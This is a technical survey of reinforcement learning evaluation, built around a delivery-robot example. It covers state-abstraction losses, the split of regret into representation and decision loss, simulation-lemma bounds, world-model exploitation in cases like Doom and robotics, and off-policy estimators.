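An agent can lose a lot of reward even when its projection passes the Markov test. When each day's weather is independent, the robot's past observations don't help it predict anything, so its projected data are Markov, but it still loses 1.8 a day. The opposite happens in Dong and colleagues' service station example. The agent's state records only whether a customer is present, while the arrival of new customers depends on the longest service time among the last dozen, so the projected process is not Markov. But the best policy is to serve everyone fast, which requires no memory, so an agent that has found this policy loses no reward from the missing history.

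Accurate predictions of the projected states don't guarantee a good abstraction either. An abstraction that merges all states into one always predicts its own next state correctly. Kandemir and Çelikok study an agent that chooses between abstractions by how well each predicts its own labels. They prove that the agent can settle on an abstraction that merges states with different best actions, and then never collect data that refute this choice. Its cumulative regret grows linearly with the number of episodes. An algorithm that judges all candidate abstractions against a shared target, the value function, avoids this problem.

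### Harmless abstractions

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compared five criteria for merging states, most of which use Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy. The optimal Q-value assumes that the agent acts optimally afterwards. A later paper by the same researchers, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarises the results for two ways of finding a policy: planning in the abstract model, and Q-learning, which estimates optimal Q-values directly from experience.

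| What merged states have in common | Planning in the abstract model | Q-learning on projected states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and transition probabilities to projected states | Optimal | Optimal |
| Q-values under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| Optimal Q-values | Optimal | Optimal |
| A best action and its value | Optimal | Optimal actions, but the estimates may not converge |
| A best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

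The criteria near the top are stricter, so they allow less merging. Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world whose states have a colour, a counter and two coordinates. Preserving the optimal Q-values requires the colour and both coordinates. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the two coordinates. Preserving only the best action requires just one coordinate, but planning with that coordinate alone gives a suboptimal policy.

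Merging states that have the same best action can make the planner choose badly in an earlier state. Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left for a reward of −1 or right for a reward of 0. Each turn leads to a courtyard where the best action is to deliver the parcel, but delivery earns 10 in the left courtyard and 2 in the right one. If we merge the courtyards because they share a best action, both turns lead to the same abstract state with the same value. The planner therefore turns right, and the robot earns a total of 2 instead of the 9 it would have earned by turning left.

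The merged representation can express the optimal policy here, since "turn left at the junction, deliver in the courtyard" doesn't require the robot to tell the courtyards apart. The planner missed this policy because it relied on an average of the two courtyards' values. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still be effective in such cases, because it looks for a good policy without using the abstract value function. The lifted policy from step 4 may therefore be worse than the best policy the agent could represent.

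The strictest criterion, which preserves the rewards and transitions, doesn't always preserve the Q-values of policies that depend on variables outside the model. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) shows this, contrary to Li, Walsh and Littman's theory, which implies that it preserves the Q-values of every policy. Suppose the day of the week affects neither the weather nor the rewards, but a human courier always takes the covered route on Tuesdays and goes outdoors on other days. Going outdoors on a Monday then has a lower Q-value than going outdoors on a Wednesday, because the courier will take the covered route the next day. A model without the day of the week is still enough to find an optimal policy, but not to evaluate this courier's policy correctly.

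### Bounds for approximate abstractions

Real states are rarely identical in any of these ways, so Abel and colleagues ask what happens when merged states are merely similar. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the optimal Q-values of any two merged states differ by at most ε for every action. Then in every state the lifted policy loses at most

2ε / (1−γ)²

compared with the optimal policy. The proof has three parts:

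- The abstract model replaces each state's Q-values with a group average. This introduces an error of at most ε at each step, and after discounting these errors add up to at most ε/(1−γ).
- The planner picks the action that looks best in the abstract model. The Q-values of this action and of the truly best one could each be wrong by ε/(1−γ), in opposite directions, so the chosen action is at most 2ε/(1−γ) worse than the best one.
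- The lifted policy may make a mistake of this size at every step. The discounted sum of these losses is at most 2ε/(1−γ)².

The bound holds for any weights, so it applies wherever the data came from, but it is very loose for long horizons. At γ = 0.99 it equals 20,000ε. Since no policy can lose more than 100, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.005, which is small compared with Q-values that can be as high as 100.

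It is usually easier to check whether merged states have similar rewards and transitions than whether they have similar optimal Q-values. If these differ by at most ε between merged states, Abel and colleagues obtain the bound

2ε [1 + γ(|S| − 1)] / (1−γ)³

where |S| is the number of real states. With 100 real states and γ = 0.99, ε would have to be below about 0.0000005 for the bound to be informative. Starre and colleagues use a tighter version, which counts projected states instead of real ones and has (1−γ)² in the denominator. With ten projected states, the threshold rises to about 0.0005.

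For episodes with a fixed length of H steps, Kandemir and Çelikok use the quantity

H × (largest reward difference) + ½H² × (largest transition difference)

where both differences are between merged states, and the transition difference adds up the absolute differences in the probabilities of reaching each projected state. This quantity limits how much value an agent can lose in one episode by treating each merged group as a single state. They prove that the bound is tight up to a constant factor, so in some environments the loss really is about that large. They also show that certain optimistic learning algorithms pay a cost of at most this order in every episode, on top of the ordinary cost of learning, and that no agent can avoid such a cost in the worst case.

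For the delivery robot, an episode is one day and the largest reward difference is 10, so the bound is 10 a day. The true loss is 1.8 a day. These bounds are useful mainly for deciding which states to merge, and measuring how much reward an agent actually loses requires an exact calculation. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a bound to choose which concepts a representation should keep, and calculates how much estimation error can affect the choice. If the estimated Q-values are wrong by at most δ, the largest Q-value difference within a merged group is at most 4δ greater than under the best available choice of concepts.

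### Representation loss and decision loss

Let π* be the optimal policy, π the agent's policy, and π_X the best policy that uses only the variables and actions in the agent's model. If V is the value in the real environment, averaged over starting states, we can add and subtract V(π_X) to split the policy error into two parts:

V(π*) − V(π) = [V(π*) − V(π_X)] + [V(π_X) − V(π)]

The first bracket is the representation loss, which no policy with the agent's representation could avoid. The second is the decision loss, which a better policy with the same representation would remove. Neither can be negative, because π* is the best policy overall and π_X is the best in a set that includes the agent's own policy. For the covered-route robot, the split is

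8.8 − 6 = (8.8 − 7) + (7 − 6)

or 2.8 = 1.8 + 1.0. Giving the robot a variable for rain would let it recover the full 2.8, while better planning with its present variables could recover at most 1.0.

In a one-step problem, the evaluator can calculate the representation loss separately for each group of merged states. Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, states the formula in terms of losses. In terms of rewards, with p(s) for the probability of state s, each group contributes

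Σ p(s) maxₐ R(s, a) − maxₐ Σ p(s) R(s, a)

In the first term, the agent picks the best action in each state separately. In the second, it has to pick one action for the whole group. For the delivery robot, the first term is 8.8 and the second is the larger of 7 and 6, so the difference is 1.8. If there are several groups, their contributions add up to the total.

A group's contribution is positive exactly when no single action is best in all of its states that have nonzero probability. If one action is best in all of those states, the agent can take it and lose nothing. Otherwise, whatever the agent does is worse than the best action in at least one of those states, and it loses something whenever that state occurs.

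A missing variable can have a large effect on reward and still be harmless. If rain reduced the outdoor reward from 10 to 7 instead of to 0, the outdoor route would still earn more than the covered one every day. A robot that didn't know about rain would have no representation loss, although its model could not explain why its reward varied from day to day.

The loss also depends on how often each state occurs. With the original rewards, it changes with the climate as follows:

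| Rainy days | Optimal policy | Best policy that ignores rain | Representation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 8.8 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 8.4 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 7.6 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

The loss is greatest at 40%, where the two routes are equally good on average. Huang works out the symmetrical case, in which two states have different correct actions and either mistake gives a loss of 1. If the two states have total probability m, and one of them makes up a fraction p of it, they add m × min(p, 1−p) to the loss. This amount is greatest when the two states are equally likely.

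The losses in the same table explain what happened to the robot trained in the wet season. In a climate with 60% rain, it has a representation loss of 1.6 but no decision loss, because the covered route is the best choice for a robot that can't represent rain. In the usual climate, the same policy has a representation loss of 1.8 and a decision loss of 1.0. Evaluators should therefore calculate both losses for the conditions the agent will operate in.

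### Memory and information in sequential problems

When an agent makes a series of decisions, it can sometimes infer a hidden variable from past events. In the climate where the weather persists, a robot with no variable for rain could still remember its recent routes and rewards. If it takes the outdoor route until it earns 0, takes the covered route for the next three days, and then tries the outdoor route again, it averages 7.98 a day in the long run. No policy based only on past routes and rewards does better, and a robot with no memory can't average more than 7.

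Returning to the outdoor route after three days lets the robot learn whether the dry weather is back, and if it is, the robot can expect several good days in a row. The chance of dry weather on the day it returns is only 41%, so for that day alone the outdoor route is worth 4.1 on average, while the covered route is worth 6. An evaluator who applied the one-step formula day by day would therefore wrongly count this exploration as decision loss.

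For a covered-route robot in this climate, the policy error of 2.8 has three parts. The robot loses 0.82 because past routes and rewards don't fully reveal today's weather (8.8 − 7.98), another 0.98 because it has no memory (7.98 − 7), and 1.0 because it chooses the wrong route given what it can represent. If the robot's representation included its past routes and rewards, the representation loss would be 0.82 and the decision loss would be 1.98.

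Huang compares the agent with the best use of its full history, so the first 0.82 would not count against the representation, because it comes from the limits on what the robot can observe. Huang notes that a representation can be inadequate in this sense only if it is coarser than the belief state, which is always enough for optimal control. If the robot had a camera that showed the rain, the whole 1.8 would count against the representation.

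Memory helps only if the history contains information about the hidden variable, which it doesn't when each day's weather is independent. Starre and colleagues repeat a well-known warning that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily bad in partially observable problems. The warning doesn't apply when merged states have exactly the same rewards and transitions, because the projected process is then an MDP.

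The best policy without memory may also have to act at random. For example, suppose a corridor has a charging point in the middle and an identical-looking door at each end, and a robot starts at one of the doors at random. If it always moves right, it reaches the charger from the left-hand door but bumps into a wall forever at the right-hand one. If it tosses a coin at each step to choose its direction, it reaches the charger from either door, after two attempts on average. In a one-step problem, some fixed action is always at least as good as any random mix, but in a sequential problem the evaluator has to state whether π_X may use randomness, because that changes the representation loss.

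Finding π_X can be hard in a large sequential problem, but any policy the agent could represent bounds both losses. If its value is v, the representation loss is at most V(π*) − v and the decision loss is at least v − V(π). For example, an evaluator might test a policy with memory that takes the covered route for only one day after earning 0, and find that it earns 7.74 a day. Then a robot with memory has a representation loss of at most 1.06, and if it always takes the covered route, its decision loss is at least 1.74. The true values are 0.82 and 1.98.

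### Recent versions of the split

Three papers from 2026 divide regret in this way. Huang claims no novelty for the formula and traces it to much older work by the statisticians David Blackwell and Lucien Le Cam, who compared experiments by how well people could make decisions with the results. In their theory, a projection can never improve the best achievable decision, because it discards information. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula reduces to the Bayes error, which is how often the best possible classifier will be wrong.

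*TTSE* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the split to agents built on large language models. Its system stores facts about the environment separately from tips about how to act. The paper divides the system's excess loss into representation regret, which arises because the facts omit something, and execution regret, which arises because the agent acts badly given those facts. The comparison policy is the best policy the tips can express, so limits on what they can express can also add to representation regret.

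They also prove a bound on representation regret for a representation that tries to identify a hidden condition. If the tips can express the policy of acting as if the identification were correct, the regret is at most the probability of a wrong identification times the largest loss from acting on one. Suppose the delivery robot had a rain sensor that was wrong 10% of the time. The worst mistake is to go outdoors in the rain, which loses 6, so the bound is 0.6 a day. The actual loss is 0.46 a day, because a false alarm on a dry day loses only 4.

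Pei and colleagues tested the two stores, facts and tips, separately on a benchmark of business tasks. The average score was 0.26 with both, 0.24 with tips alone, 0.19 with facts alone and 0.09 with neither. They describe these results as consistent with their decomposition but not a direct test of it, which is fair, since they didn't measure either kind of regret. They also didn't test whether the small gap between using both stores and using tips alone was statistically significant.

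Bennett (2026), in *Regret Is Weighted Forgetting*, considers agents that bet on yes-or-no questions and derives an exact split of their loss into a part made unavoidable by merging situations and a part due to how the agent bets. In one example, an agent would lose 0.20 on a group of merged situations if it always bet "yes" and 0.30 if it always bet "no". If it bets "yes" 80% of the time, it loses 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.22. Merging the situations makes 0.20 of this loss unavoidable, and the other 0.02 comes from sometimes betting "no". Bennett acknowledges that the unavoidable part is a weighted Bayes error.

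The main practical difference is that Bennett normalises regret, dividing the loss in each situation by the best value achievable there, while Huang leaves it in the original units. This can change which policy looks best. In the delivery robot's original environment, going outdoors in the rain loses all 6 available, a normalised regret of 1. Taking the covered route on a dry day loses 4 of the 10 available, a normalised regret of 0.4. If it rains 30% of the time, always going outdoors has an average normalised regret of 0.30, while always taking the covered route has 0.28.

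On the normalised scale, the covered-route robot has the best policy available to it and no decision loss, although it earns 1.0 a day less than the outdoor robot. If the aim is to collect as much reward as possible, the evaluator should calculate the split in units of reward before any rescaling, which should divide every term by the same number.

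## Bounding the damage from model error and checking for reversed rankings

An evaluator needs to know how much reward policies earn in the real environment to calculate representation loss and decision loss. When running a policy there is too slow or too dangerous, the evaluator may still know roughly how wrong the model is about a single step. The simulation lemma turns this one-step error into a bound on the error in the model's estimate of a policy's value.

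### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in 2002 to analyse exploration. It assumes that the model and the environment have the same states and actions, and the version here also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ρ be the model's largest reward error for any state and action, and let δ be its largest error in the next-state distribution, measured by total variation distance, as in Rigter and colleagues' bound.

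For a fixed policy, let V(s) be the true value of state s and V̂(s) its value in the model. Subtracting one recursion from the other gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = (R − R̂) + γ Σ (P − P̂) V(s′) + γ Σ P̂ (V(s′) − V̂(s′))

where R and P are the reward and transition probabilities from s under the policy, and R̂ and P̂ are the model's versions of them. The first term is at most ρ. The second comes from probability that the model gives to the wrong next states. The model misplaces at most δ of the probability, and the values of two states can't differ by more than 1/(1−γ), so this term is at most γδ/(1−γ). The third term is an average of the same value error one step later. If D is the largest value error in any state, then D ≤ ρ + γδ/(1−γ) + γD. Solving for D gives the classical lemma:

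D ≤ ρ/(1−γ) + γδ/(1−γ)²

The effective horizon is squared in the second term because the model can be wrong at every step, and each error can affect all the reward that follows. The bounds by Rigter and colleagues and by Abel and colleagues contain the same squared factor.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this derivation overcounts. It lets the model misplace another δ of the probability at every step, so with δ = 0.01 the model would have misplaced 200% of the probability after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr instead keep track of the probability on which the model and the environment still agree. If both start in the same state, they agree on at least 1 − δ of the probability after one step and on at least (1−δ)ᵗ after t steps. Where they agree, the rewards differ by at most ρ, and elsewhere by at most 1. Discounting these errors and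 adding them up gives

D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ρ)/(1−γ(1−δ))

The original measures transition error by the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice δ. The bound also has a version for undiscounted episodes of H steps. With correct rewards, δ = 0.01 and H = 100, the new bound on the value error is 36.6 and the old one is 49.5.

### A missed 1% risk

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step while it is in service, but has a 1% chance at every step of falling into a canal, after which it receives nothing. The model assigns this accident zero probability and is otherwise correct. The robot's expected discounted return is 1/(1−γ) in the model but 1/(1−0.99γ) in the environment, because the risk of an accident reduces the weight of future rewards in the same way as extra discounting.

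| γ | Value in the model | True value | Value error | Classical bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.17 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 909 | 9,990 |

At γ = 0.9 the missing risk hardly matters, and the classical bound is nearly exact. At γ = 0.99 the model overestimates the robot's value by a factor of two, and the classical bound is twice the real error. At γ = 0.999 the classical bound is ten times the largest value any policy could have, so it is useless. Lobel and Parr's bound equals the real error in every row. Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound can hold in general, using essentially the same chain but with the accident in the model instead of the environment.

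The lemma bounds the difference between a policy's values in the model and the environment by D, but evaluators often want to know how good the policy chosen using the model is. Its policy error is at most 2D, because the model's value for the truly optimal policy may be too low by up to D and its value for the chosen policy too high by up to D. For a 1% transition error, this limits the policy error to 1.65 at γ = 0.9 and 99.5 at γ = 0.99, where no policy could lose more than 100.

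Evaluators seldom know ρ and δ, because both are maxima over every state and action, including ones that nobody has tried. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) uses a bound that averages the transition error over the states and actions a policy visits. This average is easier to estimate, but the evaluator needs data from that policy or a similar one.

The bound can also be large when a forecast is right on average. The delivery robot without a variable for rain expects 7 from the outdoor route in any weather. Its largest reward error is 7, which is how far off its forecast is on a rainy day. The forecast is correct when averaged over dry and rainy days, but the bound is still large because it has to hold for every starting state.

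### Accurate models and useful models

A very inaccurate model can still give every policy the right value, in which case the simulation lemma's bound is much larger than the actual value error. Suppose the robot spends each night in one of two identical garages, chosen by a coin toss, but the model predicts that it will always use the first. The transition error δ is 0.5, so at γ = 0.9 even the tight bound allows a value error of 8.2 out of a possible 10. The actual value error is zero because the two garages are equally good.

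Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, specify precisely when such mistakes are harmless. A Bellman update takes a guess v of the next states' values and computes the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of v. A model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies and a set of functions v if it produces the same updates as the environment for all of them. The one-garage model meets this condition for any v that values the garages equally, but not for a v that values one of them more, as v should if only one had a charger.

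Adding policies or functions to the sets rules out more models. If the sets contain every policy and every function, a model has to match all the rewards and transition probabilities. Smaller sets allow simpler models, and Grimm and colleagues argue that this explains the success of MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess by planning with a learned model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, notes that ordinary model learning ignores how the model will be used and so may use capacity on irrelevant details. However, a model may be equivalent for the policies its designers had in mind and still mislead someone evaluating a new one.

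Conversely, a very accurate model can lead to a bad policy. Suppose the robot can avoid the canal by taking an inland road that gives a reward of 0.9 per step with no risk. At γ = 0.99, the model values the canal road at 100 and the inland road at 90, so the robot takes the canal road. The true values are 50.3 and 90. At γ = 0.9, the model's values are 10 and 9 and the true values are 9.17 and 9, so the canal road is better. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but its error changes the decision only at γ = 0.99.

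*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem, which is that developers usually train a model to give high probability to the next observation and then hope that planning with it will produce high reward. In the paper's experiments, better one-step prediction did not always come with better control. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) explains that an agent may do badly with an accurate model by seeking out the few states where the model is wrong, or do well with an inaccurate one by behaving in ways that never expose its errors. The paper proposes training the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected return.

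Improving a model's accuracy still has some value, though *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites evidence that further gains help the policy less and less. The paper also notes a theoretical argument for one-step learning, which is that one-step transitions contain all the information a Bayesian agent needs to learn the model and choose a policy. But that argument concerns what an ideal agent could do with the data, so a low prediction error alone does not show that a developer's policy is good.

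### Reversed rankings

Value errors can be large without leading to a bad choice. Suppose the outdoor route is worth 7 and the covered route is worth 6. The delivery robot that learned from the courier's records values the outdoor route at 10, and the one that learned in the wet season values it at 4. Both are wrong by 3, but only the second robot wrongly ranks the outdoor route below the covered one.

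*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by such reversals. A model M̂ is exploitable if the set of policies under consideration contains two policies π and π′ such that

V(π, M) > V(π′, M) and V(π′, M̂) > V(π, M̂)

The paper treats the rewards as known, so the two values differ only because of errors in the modeled transitions, as with the canal road at γ = 0.99. The analogous problem with a wrong reward function is reward hacking, where a policy scores well on the stated reward and badly on the intended one.

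The main theorem implies that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable if the set of policies is rich enough. For example, suppose a robot's policy has two probabilities, x and y, that can vary freely. Near the current policy, the true value rises at a rate of 3 as x increases and 1 as y increases. In the model, the rates are 3 and 2. Both of the model's rates have the correct sign, and the rate for x is exactly correct. But if we raise x by 0.02 and lower y by 0.04, the true value rises by 0.02 while the model's value falls by 0.02, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair.

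In general, a policy's value has a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the action probabilities raise it fastest. Unless the gradients in the model and the environment point in the same direction, some small change raises one value and lowers the other. Avoiding a reversed pair therefore requires the gradients to point in the same direction everywhere, and the paper proves that the model and the environment then rank all policies identically. The proof extends agreement in a small region to the whole set of policies by using the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities.

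If a set of policies contains one whose action probabilities can all shift slightly, in any direction, without the policy leaving the set, then a model is safe from exploitation only if it ranks every policy in the set correctly or gives them all the same value. Restricting the agent to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose value is within some small distance of the optimum, and for nearly deterministic policies.

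However, evaluators often compare a handful of finished policies, and the theorem doesn't apply to finite sets like these. A useful but imperfect model may reverse the order of two policies in some finite sets but not others, and the paper leaves open whether any simple condition could guarantee a correct ranking. Evaluators therefore have to check the order of the specific policies they are comparing.

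### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also defines a version with a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if the environment prefers π to π′ by more than ε and the model prefers π′ to π by more than ε. If we add these two inequalities, the model's errors about the two policies must come to more than 2ε in total. Each error is at most Lobel and Parr's bound, so no such reversal can occur if that bound is at most ε. Solving for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) gives the longest one for which this is guaranteed:

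H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is √400 = 20 and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11, or γ of about 0.91. Policies can then be worth up to 11, so a tolerance of 1 is about 9% of the maximum. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 here. An effective horizon of 100 at the same tolerance would require a model transition error of about 0.0001, a hundred times smaller.

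The formula cannot be improved without more information about the model. Suppose a robot can take either of two roads, and both give a reward of 1 per step. One road has a 1% risk per step of ending in the canal, but the model assigns that risk to the other road. With an effective horizon of 11, the safe road is worth 11 and the risky one 10, while the model values the safe road at 10 and the risky one at 11. The reversal is exactly 1, which equals the tolerance, so any longer horizon would exceed it.

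Most models are not wrong in such a damaging way. The paper gives two exploitable examples with three states and γ = 0.9, using policies that each have the same action probabilities in every state. In the first, the transition error was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, while the guarantee allowed up to 8.79. The second had a smaller error, 0.64, but its largest reversal was greater, at 4.35, with up to 8.52 allowed. The bound was therefore very loose for the first model.

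The theorem also doesn't show that training will find a reversed pair. An optimiser looks for policies with high value in the model, and it may never come across one that is much worse in reality. *Dream-MPC* (2026), whose planner searches for the best actions inside a learned model, reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a task of swinging up a two-link arm, across three training seeds with ten episodes each. The paper suggests that the planner avoided exploitation because it looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. This explanation fits the safe-horizon result, but the evidence comes from only one task, and accurate forecasts for the chosen policy don't show that the model would have ranked other policies correctly.

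These results assume finitely many states and an agent that can observe its current state. They don't cover partial models such as the delivery robot's, although the wet-season robot shows that such models can also reverse rankings.

### Cases of exploitation

The best-known example is *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network on recordings of random play to imitate a scenario from the video game *Doom* in which the player dodges fireballs. They then trained a policy entirely inside this model. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. A "temperature" setting controls how random the model's predictions are.

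| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy got a nearly perfect score in the model but did no better in the real game than random play, which scored 210. In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber saw a policy exploit the model by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from firing and even made fireballs disappear as they formed. They point out that the policy could also read the model's internal state, which no player of the real game can do. Raising the temperature added randomness that made these exploits unreliable, so the policy had to learn to dodge. But at a temperature of 1.30, the modeled game became so erratic that the policy's score in the real game fell again.

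Someone who picked the policy with the highest score in its own model would have chosen the worst of the five. This differs slightly from the formal definition of a reversed pair, which requires the policies to be scored at the same temperature. Here, each policy was scored in a model with a different temperature.

Talvitie's example, a simple game called Shooter, shows the opposite mistake, where a model undervalues good actions. Each shot loses 1 point, a bullseye earns 20 and any other hit earns 10. The model predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of pixels around it. When the patch is too small to include the bullet below a target, the model draws the explosion incorrectly. Talvitie gave the planner a reward function that was right about every image the real game can produce. But the function detected hits from correctly drawn explosions, so it often missed hits in the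 model's images. Planning failed badly because shooting appeared to lose points without earning any.

Talvitie then trained the reward function on the model's own images, pairing each with the reward the real game gave at the same point. The model still got the explosions wrong, but the agent now performed about as well as one planning with a perfect model. The evaluator should test the model and its reward function together, because each can look fine when tested alone.

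*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) gives the most detailed recent case, a policy for a battle game between two teams of five heroes. Kieto trained the policy entirely on a learned model's imagined games of 1,400 time steps and tested it in the real game against the built-in opponent. In two training runs, the policy improved until it won about 30 of 60 real games from the stronger starting side, then fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. This happened repeatedly, even though Kieto kept retraining the model on the policy's latest real games.

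Nothing Kieto measured inside the model gave a useful warning of collapse. During the collapse in one run, reward in the model had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins, and no other internal measure had a correlation above 0.37 in absolute value. The numbers of kills and deaths in real games had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. The policy was learning to avoid fights, because the model predicted too much reward for safe play and the training reward penalised deaths. The collapses stopped when Kieto removed the penalty for deaths and added a penalty for moving away from the policy that had done best in real games so far. The final policy won 70% of 600 new games from the stronger side. It won none from the weaker side, but the game's own program also won none from that side when it played against itself.

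Kieto also found that the original model predicted the right number of tower falls on its training data but 1.79 times the real number in the final policy's games. Retraining on the policy's games reduced the ratio to 1.16. To measure the effect of the better model, Kieto froze both versions and trained the same starting policy in each, with two random seeds. The policies won 49% of real games after training in the original model and 58% after training in the retrained one. This comparison is stronger evidence about the model than the 70% result, which also reflects the other changes and comes from a single run.

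In robotics, researchers now train policies inside video models that generate the images a robot's cameras would record. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show a case where the model predicts a successful grasp but the real grasp fails. They explain that errors grow because the model builds each prediction on its own earlier images, and because training moves the policy away from the behaviour in the model's data. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), a world model predicts that a policy will pick up and empty a cup, but the policy fails in a simulator.

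Three projects have measured how much such errors matter by comparing policies trained with and without a correction. Jiang and colleagues start some imagined episodes close to the critical moments, so errors have less time to build up, and they also update the model once during training. *HaWMPO* (2026) penalises episodes that look hallucinated. *GroundedDream* (2026) aligns the model's physics more closely with the robot's. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training added to the starting policy's success rate.

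| Correction | Gain without it | Gain with it | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter imagined episodes and an updated model | 10.4 | 29.0 | Simulator |
| Penalty for hallucinated episodes | 8.1 | 15.0 | Simulator |
| Better-aligned physics | 8.0 | 20.0 | Real robot |

Training in the uncorrected models still helped by 8 to 10 points, so model errors reduced the benefit of training without making the policies worse on average. On long tasks, however, the uncorrected method in Jiang and colleagues' comparison added nothing to a success rate of 13.8%, while their own method reached 35.8%. Their method also used a different and larger video model, so their corrections may not account for the whole difference.

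Another approach is to repair the model directly. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people two imagined episodes and asking which is more realistic, rather than which is more successful, because people might prefer a robot that reaches its goal by passing through a wall. The method asks mostly about situations where several versions of the model disagree, since exploitation tends to concentrate where the model is uncertain. With 1,600 comparisons, accuracy on the transitions of a 10-by-10 maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. A program with access to the true maze answered in place of human judges, and the experiment measured the model's accuracy without testing any policies, so how much exploitation the repair prevents is unclear.

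### Re-ranking candidates in the real environment

The most direct check for a reversed ranking is to run the candidate policies in the real environment and compare their order with the model's ranking. The candidates should include the policy the model ranks highest, an earlier version of that policy from before it was heavily optimised in the model, and the system already in service. A model may rank ordinary policies correctly and still be badly wrong about one that training has fitted to the model's errors. *PrimeSim* (2026), which presents a world model for robots, therefore sets separate tests for whether the model ranks fixed policies correctly and whether training a policy inside it works.

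Even a few runs can reveal a large reversal. The wet-season robot expects to average 4 a day outdoors and 6 on the covered route, while the true averages are 7 and 6. If the evaluator sends it outdoors for ten days in the usual climate, there is a 65% chance that it will average more than 6, a 20% chance that it will average exactly 6 and a 15% chance that it will average less, which would seem to confirm the wrong ranking. Over 100 days, the chance that it will average less than 6 falls to about 1%.

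When a task can only succeed or fail, detecting a small difference between policies takes many runs. *PlayWorld* (2026) used 20 real runs per policy to check a robot simulator. At that number, a policy with a 50% success rate will outscore one with a 70% rate in about 7% of comparisons, and will outscore one with a 60% rate in about 20%. Evaluators should decide beforehand how large a reversal would matter, and spend most of their runs on pairs where the model predicts a clear difference or where choosing the wrong policy would have serious consequences. Using the same starting conditions for every candidate usually reduces the noise.

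If the evaluator uses real runs to choose a policy, the policy's final score should come from new runs, because luck probably raised its score a little in the first ones. Kieto's best policy before the continuous retraining won 45% of the games used for selection but only 34% of new ones. The evaluator also has to repeat the check as training continues, since Kieto's policies could go from their best results to almost no wins within six updates. This can take many real games. Kieto used about 46,000, mostly to choose between versions of the policy, and suggests that counting kills and deaths in a few games per update could replace most of those games.

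## Estimating performance from logged data

Sometimes an evaluator cannot run a policy, for example because it would prescribe drugs to patients. Records of existing decisions, such as doctors' past prescriptions, may still show how well the policy would do. Off-policy evaluation uses such records, produced by a logging policy b, to estimate the value of a different target policy π.

### Four estimators

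The most direct method is to fit a world model to the records and simulate the target policy in it. The estimate is V(π, M̂), the average discounted return over many simulated runs. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the logging policy chose its actions, but the model has to be accurate for the states the target policy reaches and the actions it takes there. If the model class is misspecified, more data won't remove the resulting error.

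A model that leaves out history can rank policies wrongly. In the climate where the weather persists, a robot that avoids the outdoor route for three days after earning 0 averages 7.98 a day. A fitted model with a single state at the depot treats each day's outdoor reward as an independent draw, so it predicts only 6.5 a day for this policy and wrongly ranks it below always going outdoors, for which it predicts 7.

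Importance sampling needs no world model. It reweights the logged runs so that they resemble the runs the target policy would have produced. With n runs and Gᵢ for the return of run i, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ Gᵢ, where wᵢ is the product of π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ) over the steps of run i

Suppose a courier chose the route by coin toss each morning, and the evaluator wants the value of always going outdoors. Outdoor days get a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and covered days a weight of 0. Half the days were outdoor, with an average reward of 7, so the estimate is 0.5 × 2 × 7 = 7. This is correct even if the records omit the rain, because the coin toss did not depend on it.

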